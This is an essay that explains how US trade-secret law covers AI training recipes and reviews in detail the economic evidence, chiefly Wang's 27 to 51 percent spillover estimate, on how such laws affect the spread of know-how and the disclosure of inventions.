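# Trade-secret protection of AI training know-how: its effect on the spread of capabilities and on the sharing of safety techniques

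## What trade-secret law protects and how a training recipe falls under it

Trade-secret law lets a company sue people who take or leak valuable information it keeps confidential. Developers of the most capable AI models rely on this law to guard their training methods. Does this protection slow their rivals, and does it also hold back methods that make AI safer?

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on an enormous body of text and then on further exercises. The training recipe is the know-how for doing this well. It includes what data to use and in what proportions, which settings to choose, how to order the stages of training, which practice tasks to give the model, and what went wrong in earlier attempts. A competitor with the recipe and enough computing power can train a comparable model from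 scratch, whereas someone who steals only the weights can run the model but learns rather little about how to build the next one. Engineers can remember a good part of the recipe, so the rules on what knowledge they may take to a new job matter at least as much as the rules on theft.

### The definition and its two tests

American trade-secret law grew out of state court decisions. In 1979 a national body that drafts model state laws approved the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA). It amended the act in 1985, and nearly every state has enacted it. Congress added a federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), in 2016 and based it on the UTSA, so the two are almost identical in substance, as the law-review article *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* points out.

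The federal definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific, technical and engineering information, including formulas, methods, processes and codes. Such information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner does not have to register the secret or apply for protection. Protection has no fixed term and lasts as long as the information stays valuable and secret, as Thomas (2010) explained to Congress in *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy*.

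The value condition depends on what competitors know. The official comments on the UTSA, published with the act by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), give the example of a method of casting metal that is unknown to the general public but well known to foundries, so no foundry can claim it as a secret. Two or three companies may each own the same secret if each found it independently, but once all the main competitors know it, it is no longer a trade secret. This could matter a good deal in AI, where few companies train models at the frontier. Some of what each company guards may already be known to all the others, and therefore unprotected, but none of them can easily tell which parts.

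The requirement to take protective measures is usually easy to meet. The drafters mention telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need to know, and controlling entry to the plant, and they add that courts do not require extreme or unduly expensive precautions. The requirement is harder to meet for software sold to the public. The legal scholar Camilla Hrdy, in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), notes that courts give great deference to passwords, compiled code and restrictive terms of use, but doubts that a company has reasonably guarded anything a user can extract with simple prompting. Her doubt applies to instructions hidden in a chatbot but mostly not to a training recipe, since the user of a finished model never handles the recipe.

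### What counts as taking a secret, and what does not

The owner of a trade secret can sue only for misappropriation and has no monopoly over the information. Misappropriation means acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from improper means or a breach of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and inducing someone else to break a duty of secrecy. An AI company that hires a rival's engineer and uses what the engineer had promised to keep confidential can therefore be liable along with the engineer, if it had reason to know of the breach.

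An owner who wins a trade-secret case can obtain a court order against further use. The owner can also recover its losses and the other side's gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* allows a further award of up to twice the damages. In extraordinary circumstances, a federal court may order the seizure of property before the accused party has heard of the case. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 also makes theft of trade secrets a federal crime.

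These remedies have limits that matter in a fast-moving field. Under the UTSA, a court order should last only as long as it takes to cancel the "lead time" the wrongdoer gained over honest competitors. If those competitors would have found a training method within a year anyway, the order should end after about a year, and a lawsuit can easily take longer than that. Under the DTSA, a court cannot stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation "and not merely on the information the ...".

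A competitor may lawfully acquire the same knowledge by inventing the method independently, licensing it, reading about it in published literature or reverse-engineering it, which means working backward from a product obtained honestly. The UTSA's drafters cite a case in which a camera's maker sold it without restriction, although a buyer could uncover its alleged secrets in several days; the court gave the maker no relief. A commercial AI model is harder to reverse-engineer than a camera, because the customer usually receives answers over the internet and never holds the machine. Rutgers Law, summarising an article by Hrdy, reports that companies like OpenAI also bind users to terms that limit reverse engineering. Distillation is the practice of collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* treats whether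 a rival may do this as a harder question than the status of the training methods themselves.

Employees may also take their general skill with them when they leave. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, which guides federal trials in California and other western states, excludes from trade secrets the "personal skills, talents, or abilities" that an employee develops at work. But facts that the employee has memorised can still be secrets. So an engineer who has become good at spotting a failing training run may use that ability anywhere, but may not reproduce the former employer's confidential schedule of settings from memory. Many half-remembered numbers and hunches about what tends to work fall between those two cases, and it is hard to see how a jury would sort them cleanly.

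### The recipe, item by item

The data mixture can be a trade secret even though much of the text comes from the open web. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, a novel compilation of public information can qualify even if every part of it is generally known. A developer can therefore own the choice of sources, the filters and the proportions without owning the text itself. Some datasets are private to begin with. Their owners withhold them partly for competitive advantage and partly because data-protection law may restrict their release, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

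Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer fixes for a training run, such as how much the program adjusts the weights at each step. The UTSA's drafters meant the words "method, technique" to include know-how, which covers a way of choosing such settings. Ordinary values that anyone can look up in published papers fail the value condition. A particular combination plausibly meets it if the combination works at very large scale and the developer found it only through costly trials.

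Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks, and the software that grades the attempts, are files and code, so they clearly fall within the definition of a trade secret. In *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, the law firm Steptoe lists reinforcement datasets and protocols among a developer's "crown jewels", along with safety components. A developer that follows such advice will therefore treat part of its safety work as property to guard from the start.

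Records of failed runs also qualify. An older statement of the law required the owner to be using the secret continuously in its business. The UTSA dropped that requirement, and its drafters gave the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work, which lawyers call negative know-how. Such knowledge must be worth a lot in AI. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* put the cost of training a commercial model on the order of tens of millions of dollars, and a rival that knows which experiments to skip saves some of that money. Negative know-how would also be the hardest item for an owner to defend in practice, because an engineer who knows that an approach fails can hardly avoid using that knowledge at the next job, and skipping an experiment leaves no evidence.

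On paper, a training recipe qualifies. According to Mondaq's analysis, proprietary training methods "comfortably satisfy" the statutory criteria. That is a lawyer's reading of the statute, and an owner would still have to prove each element in court. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 stressed that an owner must also define its secrets with reasonable particularity, and they advised developers to separate an AI system into components to do so. A specific mixture or schedule might meet that requirement, but "our training recipe" would be too vague.

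### Why developers prefer secrecy to patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary exclusive right to an invention in exchange for disclosing it. For a training method, this is a bad trade. The patent office typically publishes an application within 18 months of filing, which is a long time in this industry but far shorter than a secret can last. The method may also be ineligible, because since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014) applicants have had trouble patenting software ideas that examiners regard as abstract. If a court later invalidates the patent, the inventor loses the exclusive right after having disclosed the method to competitors.

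Even a valid patent might be useless. Hrdy reports an argument from the lawyer Ken Corsello that information that qualifies as a trade secret is by definition hard to ascertain from outside, so the owner of a patent on the same information would struggle to detect infringement. A company cannot easily inspect a rival's training run. This seems the strongest of the objections, since no reform of patent eligibility would remove it. Methods that an AI system devises without human help face another obstacle, because US patent law requires a human inventor, a requirement that trade-secret law lacks.

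Copyright fits no better, because it can protect the text of a training program, but a competitor can write new code for the same method without copying anything it covers. Trade-secret protection can cover purely mathematical concepts and training data, which Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) describes as historically outside both patent and copyright.

Publishing a method in a paper permanently ends its trade-secret protection, because competitors can then readily ascertain it. A leak has the same effect once the industry has absorbed the information, although the owner keeps its claim against those who leaked it. Because a developer can publish later but cannot undo a publication, a cautious company will tend to wait whenever a safety paper might reveal something about training. The UTSA's drafters regarded controlled disclosure to employees and licensees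 as consistent with secrecy, so a company can share a method under a confidentiality agreement without forfeiting protection.

### Legal protection and practical secrecy

Much of a recipe's secrecy comes from developers' own practices rather than from law. They restrict who can open which files, divide projects into compartments and leave details out of their papers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a "least privilege" rule for model weights, under which staff have access only while they need it. It adds that, in principle, developers should protect every stage from data to final training. Its reasons include protecting intellectual property and preventing attackers from misusing a stolen model. The second reason would apply regardless of trade-secret law.

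Practical secrecy and legal protection overlap, since an owner that takes no practical steps to keep a secret has no legal claim. If a legislature abolished trade-secret law, a developer could still say nothing, lock its files and hold its staff to confidentiality contracts, which the UTSA leaves to other law. But it would lose its claim against people with whom it has no contract, above all a rival that hires its engineer or receives its stolen files. It might respond by restricting access to information more tightly, though Thomas observes that need-to-know rules can hinder employees' development and the running of the firm. Evidence about the effect of the statutes therefore concerns only one of several causes of secrecy, and weakening the statutes would not necessarily lead laboratories to share more.

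Economists study that effect through technology spillovers, the benefits that one firm gets from another firm's research without paying for it. Suppose one company spends a year discovering that its models learn mathematics faster if they practise on code first. If a competitor picks up the idea from a conference talk, the year it saves is a spillover. This example is lawful, and trade-secret statutes target only leaks that involve a wrong. But they may also discourage lawful leaks if companies grow nervous about hiring or employees grow nervous about talking. The finance scholar Yanzhi Wang, in *Trade Secrets Laws and Technology Spillovers*, estimated that spillovers from companies in states that had adopted the UTSA were 27 to 51 percent lower than from companies in other states.

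### Which statute applies

The UTSA applies only in states that have enacted it, and an owner normally sues under it in state court. Sources differ on how many states have adopted it. Wang counts the District of Columbia and 48 states, all but New York and Massachusetts, which was correct for the years the study covers, 1980 to 2015. But Massachusetts adopted the act in 2018, before Wang's paper came out, and became the 49th state to do so according to Orrick's *Massachusetts Enacts New Reforms on Noncompetes, Becomes 49th State to Enact UTSA* (2018). Vaquill's *Trade Secrets Enforceability by State* (2026) counts 48 because it leaves out North Carolina, whose statute has its own wording, and notes that the Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the act, counts 49. New York still relies on court decisions.

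The DTSA applies nationwide to acts on or after May 11, 2016. It lets the owner sue in federal court if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, as any model sold online does. State law remains in force, so an owner can bring claims under both. The DTSA also covers conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* lists this foreign reach as a potential difference from the UTSA. Large language models all postdate the DTSA. Their American developers have therefore had a statutory claim from the start, whether in New York or California, whereas the companies in Wang's comparison had one only in some states and years.

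## How the 27 to 51 percent estimate was made and how firm it is

Minnesota enacted the UTSA in 1980, California in 1985, Pennsylvania in 2004 and Texas in 2013, while New York and Massachusetts had not by 2015. Because states adopted the act at such different times, Wang could compare companies that had its protection with companies that lacked it in the same year, and estimate whether other firms learned less from research in the adopting states.

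It was not obvious beforehand whether the act would reduce or increase spillovers. The act makes it riskier to take a secret, which should reduce leaks. But Wang also cites a model by the economists Fosfuri and Rønde in which stronger protection lowers wages. In that model, lower wages make it cheaper for companies to locate near one another, where they learn more from each other, so the act could increase spillovers.

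The study covers 4,156 companies listed on US stock markets between 1980 and 2015, with 27,613 observations, each for one company in one year. The data end before the DTSA could reduce the differences between states. Most of the companies are manufacturers. Electronics firms make up 17.6 percent of the sample, and business services, the category that includes software, only 8.5 percent. Wang had to drop companies without patent information, so firms that rely on secrecy alone are missing.

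### How the measure works

Economists cannot directly observe ideas passing from one company to another, known as spillovers, so they infer them from their effects. If a company obtains more patents when technologically similar companies spend more on research, and its own research budget does not explain the increase, economists treat the extra patents as a sign of spillovers. Adam Jaffe introduced this approach in 1986. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) developed it further, using changes in research tax incentives to separate causation from correlation.

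The calculation starts with patents. An international scheme sorts them into technology classes, and for each company and year Wang counts the applications in each class that the US patent office eventually granted. The resulting list of counts is a vector, S. The proximity of companies i and j is

wᵢⱼ = (Sᵢ · Sⱼ) / (‖Sᵢ‖ × ‖Sⱼ‖)

The numerator multiplies the two companies' patent counts in each class and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors removes the effect of company size. Proximity is 1 if both companies spread their patents over the classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no class in common. If one company has all its patents in one class and the other splits its patents evenly between that class and a second, their proximity is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

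This measure is fairly unstable for small companies. The median firm-year has only three patents, so one application more or less can change which companies look similar. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, apply the same formula to listed US companies but pool each company's patents from 1970 to 2006. Pooling makes the measure more stable but hides changes in what a company patents over time.

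The next ingredient is each company's stock of recent research, which economists call R&D capital. This year's spending counts in full, and older spending loses a fifth of its original value with each year that passes:

Cₜ = R&Dₜ + 0.8 R&Dₜ₋₁ + 0.6 R&Dₜ₋₂ + 0.4 R&Dₜ₋₃ + 0.2 R&Dₜ₋₄

A company that has spent $100 million a year for five years therefore has R&D capital of $300 million. To find the spillover pool of company i, Wang multiplies the R&D capital of every other company by its proximity to company i and adds up the results:

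Poolᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ × Cⱼ, for all companies j other than i

The last step splits this pool in two, based on where company i's peers (other companies whose patents overlap with its own) have their headquarters. One part comes from peers in states that had the UTSA that year, and the other from peers elsewhere.

Wang illustrates the method with Questcor Pharmaceuticals, a Californian drug company. In 1999 it had 47 peers, including 17 in California, 8 in Massachusetts, 5 in New Jersey and 4 in New York. One Californian peer had a proximity of 0.9487 and R&D capital of $65.5 million, so it added $62.1 million to Questcor's pool. A Colorado peer with a proximity of 0.14 and R&D capital of $17 million added $2.4 million. Together, the peers in adopting states added about $16.8 billion.

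In this example, Wang lists New Jersey, New York, Maryland and Pennsylvania as the states without the act. But Maryland adopted it in 1989, according to the same paper's table of enactment dates, and Massachusetts should be on the list instead. The mistake matters only if it is also in the data, because the research of a major biotechnology centre would then be in the wrong pool.

With the two pools in hand, Wang estimates a regression:

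y = b₀ + b₁ log(pool from adopting states) + b₂ log(pool from other states) + controls + industry-year effects + error

Here y is an outcome for the receiving company, such as the logarithm of its number of patents. The controls in the patent equation are the company's own research spending, its sales, and the ratio of its research spending to its property, plant and equipment. The industry-year effects give each industry a separate baseline in each year, so if all chip makers patented heavily in 1999, the regression does not count that surge as a spillover. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly the outcome moves with each pool, and the 27 to 51 percent estimate comes from comparing them.

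### From coefficients to percentages

The coefficients in the patent equation are elasticities of 0.0465 for the pool from adopting states and 0.0632 for the pool from other states. When peers in adopting states have 10 percent more R&D capital, a company applies for about 0.44 percent more patents, compared with about 0.60 percent more when the peers are in other states. For a company that files a thousand applications a year, those increases are about four and six applications.

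Wang's headline figure of 27 percent is the proportional gap between the two coefficients, 1 − 0.0465/0.0632. These rounded coefficients give 26.4 percent, so Wang presumably used unrounded ones.

The 51 percent figure comes from a different outcome, R&D intensity, which is a company's research spending divided by its property, plant and equipment. The coefficient is 0.0029 for the pool from adopting states and 0.0059 for the pool from non-adopting states, and 1 − 0.0029/0.0059 is 51 percent. Because R&D intensity is measured as a ratio and not a logarithm, a 10 percent larger pool from non-adopting states goes with an increase of about 0.0006, compared with a median of 0.23. The act therefore appears to halve an effect that was already tiny.

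R&D intensity is also a less direct sign of learning than patents are. A company may spend more on research because its peers' discoveries have made its own research more productive, or because it fears falling behind, even if it has learned nothing from them. Lucking and colleagues found that companies' research spending rises with that of their direct competitors, which fits the second explanation. The 27 percent figure is therefore better evidence of the movement of know-how than the 51 percent figure is.

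The figures of 27 and 51 percent are point estimates for two different outcomes, each with its own uncertainty. They are not the ends of a confidence interval, the band within which the true value probably lies. The standard errors of the patent coefficients are 0.0061 and 0.0056. If the errors in the two coefficients were independent, the 95 percent interval around the patent figure alone would run from roughly 4 to 49 percent.

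Wang reports much stronger evidence that the two patent coefficients differ, with an F-statistic of 33.9, which would make a chance result almost impossible. The standard errors make such a high figure hard to explain. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the F-statistic would be about 4, which barely passes the conventional 5 percent test. A value of 33.9 would require a strong positive correlation between the errors, but two pools that tend to grow together usually produce a negative one. Perhaps the test left out the adjustment for repeated observations of the same company, which the standard errors include. Whatever the reason, the difference is probably less certain than the reported test suggests.

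The gap between the two kinds of state would be wider than 27 percent if it were measured per dollar of peer research. The average pool is $5.7 billion from adopting states and $3.3 billion from other states, so a 10 percent increase is $570 million for the former and $330 million for the latter. Yet the larger increase is associated with fewer extra patents.

### The other estimates

Wang repeated the analysis with profit and with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. Other versions of the patent and R&D equations use a different method or only part of the sample. The estimates vary widely.

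| Outcome and version in Wang | Coefficient, adopting states | Coefficient, other states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, main version | 0.0465 | 0.0632 | 27% |
| R&D intensity, main version | 0.0029 | 0.0059 | 51% |
| Profit | 0.0060 | 0.0174 | 66% |
| Tobin's Q | 0.0061 | 0.0242 | 75% |
| Patents, instrumental variable | 0.0225 | 0.0690 | 67% |
| R&D intensity, instrumental variable | 0.0038 | 0.0045 | 16% |
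| Patents, receiving firm in an adopting state | 0.0337 | 0.0610 | 45% |
| Patents, receiving firm in another state | 0.0435 | 0.0761 | 43% |

In the profit equation, the coefficient for adopting states is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its standard error is 0.0053, so the data are also compatible with an effect nearly as large as the one for other states. This evidence is too weak to support Wang's conclusion that the act eliminates the effect of peers' research on profit and therefore seems to impede economic growth.

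Research by other companies can also hurt a firm, which complicates the results for profit and market value. Lucking and colleagues find that research by companies using similar technology raises a firm's market value, while research by companies selling similar products lowers it because those rivals take its customers. Wang does not measure rivalry separately and relies on the industry-year effects to account for competitive conditions. If a firm's closest rivals tend to be in adopting states, lost sales could explain part of the 66 and 75 percent gaps.

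The instrumental-variable estimates address another possible source of error. A breakthrough in a field might lead a company and its peers to do more research at the same time, and the company's extra patents would then look like a spillover even if it had learned nothing from its peers. The standard remedy is to find an event that changes the peers' research spending but has no other connection with the company's patents.

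Wang takes such an event from *Do Powerful Politicians Cause Corporate Downsizing?* (Cohen, Coval and Malloy, 2011). When a member of Congress becomes chair of an influential committee, federal money flows to the chair's home state, and companies there cut investment. Chairs are usually chosen by seniority, so the timing should have little to do with business conditions. Wang predicts each peer's research spending from a variable for new chairs and from the peer's size, cash holdings and book-to-market ratio, then rebuilds the pools from the predictions.

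The estimates for adopting states remain lower, so Wang's description of the results as unchanged is right about their direction but not their size. The patent gap grows from 27 to 67 percent, while the R&D-intensity gap shrinks from 51 to 16 percent and is no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.063).

The instrument is also weak. Its F-statistic, which here measures how well it predicts the peers' spending, is 8.25. Wang compares this with a threshold of 8, but a common rule of thumb is at least 10. The tax-credit instruments that Lucking and colleagues use have F-statistics between 217 and 4,184. Wang also tried tax changes as an instrument and found similar but slightly weaker results. Wang prefers the committee chairs because governments may change taxes in response to the economy.

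The committee-chair method is disputed. Snyder and Welch challenged the original study in *Do Powerful Politicians Really Cause Corporate Downsizing?*, and Cohen, Coval and Malloy (2017) published a *Reply*. Even a perfect instrument of this kind would change how much research peers do, not which states have the UTSA. It could therefore help to show that peers' research causes patents elsewhere, but not that the act causes the difference between states.

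In the last two rows of the table, the gap is almost the same whether or not the receiving company is in an adopting state, so the law of the sender's state seems to matter in both cases. But both gaps are well above the 27 percent that Wang obtains from all companies together. This can happen when the controls behave differently in the two halves of the sample. Splitting the sample is a fairly minor change in method, yet it moves the result by more than 15 percentage points.

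The accepted manuscript of Wang's article also contains signs of copying errors. The same F-statistic, 64.6268, appears beside the R&D-intensity result and a result about inventors. The R&D-intensity and profit regressions have the same measure of fit to four digits, 0.9076, but another table gives 0.34 for the same R&D regression. The manuscript also reports that at least a quarter of firm-years have a pool that rounds to zero. Zero has no logarithm, and Wang does not explain how the regression handles such cases. These problems do not prove that the main coefficients are wrong, and the abstract of the published article gives the same range of 27 to 51 percent, but they make independent replication more desirable.

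### Inventors who change employers

To test whether the act makes companies warier of hiring each other's engineers, Wang used a Harvard database that tracks inventors from patent to patent up to 2010. Wang counted how many inventors moved to each company from its peers each year.

In the main version, more research by peers in adopting states is associated with fewer arriving inventors. When Wang uses a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events, a 10 percent increase in that research is associated with about 0.3 percent fewer arrivals. The same model gives a coefficient close to zero for peers in other states. In unreported results, Wang also finds that fewer inventors leave companies once the act applies to them.

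This supports the idea that the act discourages hiring, though not strongly. Wang describes the coefficients for non-adopting states as positive, but one of the four in the table is negative, and two of the others are small relative to their standard errors. Two Poisson versions also have very different F-statistics, 5 and 437, despite similar coefficients and standard errors.

The negative sign for adopting states is also puzzling. A company with more research going on around it has more engineers to recruit, so if the act only made recruitment harder, the link should be weaker but still positive. There may be another cause, such as companies with large research programmes tending to keep their staff.

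The migration test also does not show how much of the 27 percent gap comes from hiring. That would require estimating how much an arriving inventor adds to a company's patents, then checking whether the gap between the states shrinks once the regression accounts for arrivals, which Wang does not do. The database misses engineers who never appear on a patent, and those who work mainly with secret methods may be the least likely to appear on one.

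### How well the comparison isolates the law

The main regressions have no firm fixed effects, which would give each company its own baseline and compare it with itself in other years. Without them, the regressions also compare different companies within an industry, so lasting differences between companies can be mistaken for spillovers.

This matters because the states without the act were not a random selection. In the later years, the non-adopting pool came largely from companies in New York, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Texas. IBM, for decades the largest recipient of US patents, is based in New York. If research by companies like IBM is unusually useful to others, or if companies that work on similar technology are unusually keen to patent, the coefficient for non-adopting states will be high for reasons unrelated to trade-secret law.

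Wang addresses this in a footnote. When firm and year effects replace the industry-year effects, the patent result is "generally consistent", but the profit and Tobin's Q results are no longer significant. Wang does not mention R&D intensity there, so it is unclear whether the 51 percent figure holds under this specification.

In another footnote, Wang describes a version with state-year effects, which compare companies in the same state in the same year to remove the influence of local booms and local laws. In this version, the patent result fails while the others hold. The failure is hard to interpret because Wang removed the industry-year effects at the same time. Local conditions may have produced the original finding, or mixing different industries may have obscured a real one. Wang does not report any outcome that passes both tests.

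The evidence for spillovers is firmer than the evidence for the difference between states. Lucking and colleagues control for lasting differences between firms throughout and still find that a 10 percent larger pool goes with about 2.7 percent more patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. That is roughly three times Wang's estimate for the whole pool, although the two studies use different measures and controls. Lucking and colleagues did not examine trade-secret law.

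A more direct test would track each state before and after it adopted the act. If the act reduces spillovers, research in Pennsylvania should have become less useful to outsiders after 2004, and research in Texas after 2013, with no such decline already under way. Wang presents the staggered adoption of the act as the basis of the study, but the main estimates pool all the years and do not show what happened before and after each adoption.

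Another weak point is that Wang assigns all of a company's research to the state of its headquarters, although large companies often have laboratories in several states. For years before 1994, where one of the location databases has gaps, the study uses the company's 1994 address. Lucking and colleagues instead use the addresses of inventors on patents to estimate how much research each company does in each state. Wang acknowledges the problem and leaves it to future work. If the errors are roughly random, they put some companies in the wrong group and make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

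The rules on where to sue blur the comparison in the same way. A company can often sue either where it operates or where the defendant is, so companies in non-adopting states could sometimes use the act. Wang mentions Global Advanced Metals, a Massachusetts company that brought claims against a competitor in Nevada, which had adopted the act. The receiving company's location does seem to make a small difference, as its patents respond about 8 percent less to peers' research if its own state has adopted the act.

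Courts in the non-adopting states already protected trade secrets, so the estimate measures only the effect of this statute and cannot show what would happen without any legal protection. Wang tried to account for older court decisions by using an index of legal protection from Png's *Law and Innovation* (2017). California, for example, had some protection before 1985, so Wang counts it as protected throughout in this check. Wang reports that the conclusion still holds but does not give the figures in the article.

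Wang uses patents both to identify a company's peers and to measure what it has learned from them, but the act may itself reduce patenting. Png's *Secrecy and Patents* (2017) linked the act to 38.6 percent fewer patents after one year. If companies in adopting states keep more inventions secret, their remaining patents may misrepresent what they work on. Wang would then weight their research incorrectly, and it could look less useful to others than it is.

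In reply, Wang built an alternative pool from the R&D capital of all other companies in the same industry, without using patents. Research in non-adopting states still had a significant effect, and research in adopting states did not. This check is sensible and favours the finding. But its results are also unreported, so a reader cannot see how large the difference between the two coefficients is or whether it is significant.

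The same is true of most of the other checks. Wang reports consistent results after removing Californian companies, counting citations instead of patents, and measuring outcomes a year later. Another check uses the state where a founder went to university to account for companies' choice of location. The 51 percent result holds when Wang divides research spending by assets or employees, but becomes weak when dividing by sales, as Lucking and colleagues do. Wang suggests this is because sales fluctuate too much.

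As the article describes it, Wang's check on geographical distance multiplies each peer's contribution by its distance from the receiving company. This is odd because it gives the most weight to the companies furthest away. If spillovers weaken with distance, the nearest companies should get the most weight. The check may still help to show that the result does not depend on close neighbours, but it hardly controls for distance.

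The direction of the finding is better supported than its size. Peers' research has a lower coefficient in adopting states for every outcome and in every version Wang tabulates, and several of the measurement errors would tend to hide such a difference. But the gap ranges from 16 to 75 percent, and each outcome either fails an important check or lacks a reported result for it.

### Why a gap between states is not a national decline

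Wang points out that the regressions explain only differences between states, because the industry-year effects absorb whatever happens to an entire industry in a given year. The estimate therefore leaves out any decline that affected companies everywhere equally. Even if the 27 percent figure were exactly right, it would not mean that the UTSA reduced American technology spillovers by 27 percent.

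Suppose outsiders gain 100 units of know-how from the companies in each of two states, and one state then adopts the act. Outsiders might gain 73 units from that state and still gain 100 from the other. The gap is 27 percent, and the total has fallen from 200 to 173. But companies might also respond by looking for ideas and engineers in the state without the act. Outsiders might then gain 84 units from the adopting state and 115 from the other. The gap is again 27 percent, but the total has fallen only to 199.

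Wang considers something like this plausible and describes it as a possible "beggar thy neighbor" strategy, in which adopting states benefit at the expense of New York and Massachusetts. If those two states also adopted the act, no gap would be left to measure, and total spillovers "may or may not decline" depending on national conditions such as federal research funding. The data cannot distinguish a loss of know-how from a change in its source, so they cannot show how much spillovers would grow if every state repealed the act. Newer data cannot settle the question either, because the DTSA now covers every state.

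## What other studies of trade-secret law find

Wang's regressions compare how useful research is to outsiders, but they cannot show what companies in adopting states do differently. Other economists have studied how much companies patent, which inventions they disclose, how much they spend on research and how often they claim to have secrets.

### Fewer patents

A company that switches from patents to secrecy takes information out of circulation. Png's *Secrecy and Patents* models this choice for a product that combines several technologies. If the company patents one of them, a rival may find a way around the patent. If the company keeps it secret, the rival may uncover it. In simplified notation, the gain from patenting a technology instead of hiding it is

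gain = q × M × (r − a)

Here M is the company's profit while it has no competitor, q is the chance that the rival gets past all the other protections, r is the chance that it uncovers the secret, and a is the chance that it invents around the patent. Suppose M is $100 million, q is 50 percent, r is 40 percent and a is 20 percent. The patent is then worth $10 million more than secrecy. If a stronger law cuts r to 25 percent, the gain falls to $2.5 million, and a company will choose secrecy if patenting costs it an extra $5 million. Png describes r as the chance of reverse engineering, but the law permits reverse engineering, so r makes more sense as the chance of a leak by any route.

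A stronger trade-secret law also encourages patenting, because it makes products more profitable. Companies then bring more products to market, and each new one contains something to patent. Since the two effects oppose each other, the total number of patents could rise or fall.

Png tested this on 793 listed companies between 1984 and 1999, using an index that scores each state's law from 0 to 1 on six features, such as whether the owner must be using the secret and how large punitive damages can be. Each company's score is an average over the states where it has laboratories, which avoids Wang's assumption that all research happens at headquarters. Unlike Wang's main regressions, Png's regression also compares each company with itself over time.

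States might have adopted the UTSA for reasons that also affected patenting. Png therefore uses as instruments three uniform laws unrelated to invention, which cover the definition of death, federal liens and fraudulent transfers. States often passed these laws at around the same time as the UTSA. With these instruments, the average strengthening of trade-secret law is associated with 38.6 percent fewer patents after one year. The estimate shrinks to 33 percent after two years, 25 percent after three, 13 percent after four and 6 percent after five, and only the one-year figure is significant at the 5 percent level. Png's explanation for the shrinking estimate is that a company can stop filing patents quickly but needs years to develop additional products.

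The 38.6 percent figure is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 62 percent, and without the instruments the estimate is 6.9 percent and not statistically significant. Png prefers the larger figure as better evidence of cause and effect, but notes that the instruments give more weight to companies with laboratories in states like Illinois, which passed several of these laws close together, and less to companies in California. The larger figure is therefore a poor guide to the AI industry, which has many of its laboratories in California.

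### Inventions that outsiders cannot see

Ganglmair and Reimers (2019, revised 2024) argue in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* that how much secrecy matters depends on whether others can discover an invention by examining the product. A customer can take apart a new pump and see how its valve works, but cannot tell from a sheet of steel how the mill heated it. A patent on a hidden process, such as a training method, is hard to enforce, while secrecy works well because rivals cannot see the process to copy it.

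The 2019 version by Ganglmair and Reimers puts this into a simple rule. An inventor chooses a patent if

φ ≥ τ / (1 + λ + τ)

where φ is the invention's visibility, from 0 to 1, τ is the strength of trade-secret law, and λ is any extra benefit of holding a patent, which they set at 0.1. The UTSA raised the average value of τ from 0.071 to 0.394. This moves the threshold from about 0.06 to 0.26, so inventions with a visibility between those values switch from patents to secrecy.

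A training recipe may well have a visibility below 0.06. If so, the rule predicts that its owner will keep it secret under either law, so the act makes no difference. But the model leaves out disclosure through scientific papers, which for an AI laboratory is a more realistic alternative to secrecy than a patent.

To test the prediction, Ganglmair and Reimers used 1.45 million patents from 1976 to 2008 whose American inventors and owners were all in one state. They counted a patent as a process patent if any of its independent claims described a process. Within the same field of technology, the average strengthening of trade-secret law was associated with about 5.0 percent fewer process patents and 0.6 percent fewer product patents, though the latter figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Patenting did not change systematically shortly before states adopted the act. When the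 researchers repeated the analysis with adoption dates set one to four years too early, they found no effect on the share of process patents.

For all patents together, the decline is 2.3 percent, much closer to Png's 6.9 percent than to 38.6 percent. The timing also differs: Png finds an effect that fades within five years, while Ganglmair and Reimers find that patenting kept falling after adoption. Patenting does seem to fall, but probably by less than 10 percent.

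The shift away from process patents comes mostly from small applicants and from fields such as chemicals and drugs, where companies tend to rely on either patents or secrecy. The shift is tiny and statistically insignificant in fields such as telecommunications and semiconductors, where companies combine the two. In computers and communications, the 2019 version finds that process patents became more common, but this increase disappears when software patents are excluded. Applicants often write software patents as processes regardless of what they cover. The evidence of lost disclosure is therefore weakest in the fields closest to AI.

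### More research, and what others can build on it

Companies that can protect their discoveries have more reason to make them. Studying 1979 to 1998, Png finds that the UTSA was associated with higher research spending among larger companies and in high-tech industries. The increase for an average company was 3.2 percent in pharmaceuticals and 3.1 percent in computers and office equipment. Makers of soaps and cleaners, and of industrial machinery, showed no significant change.

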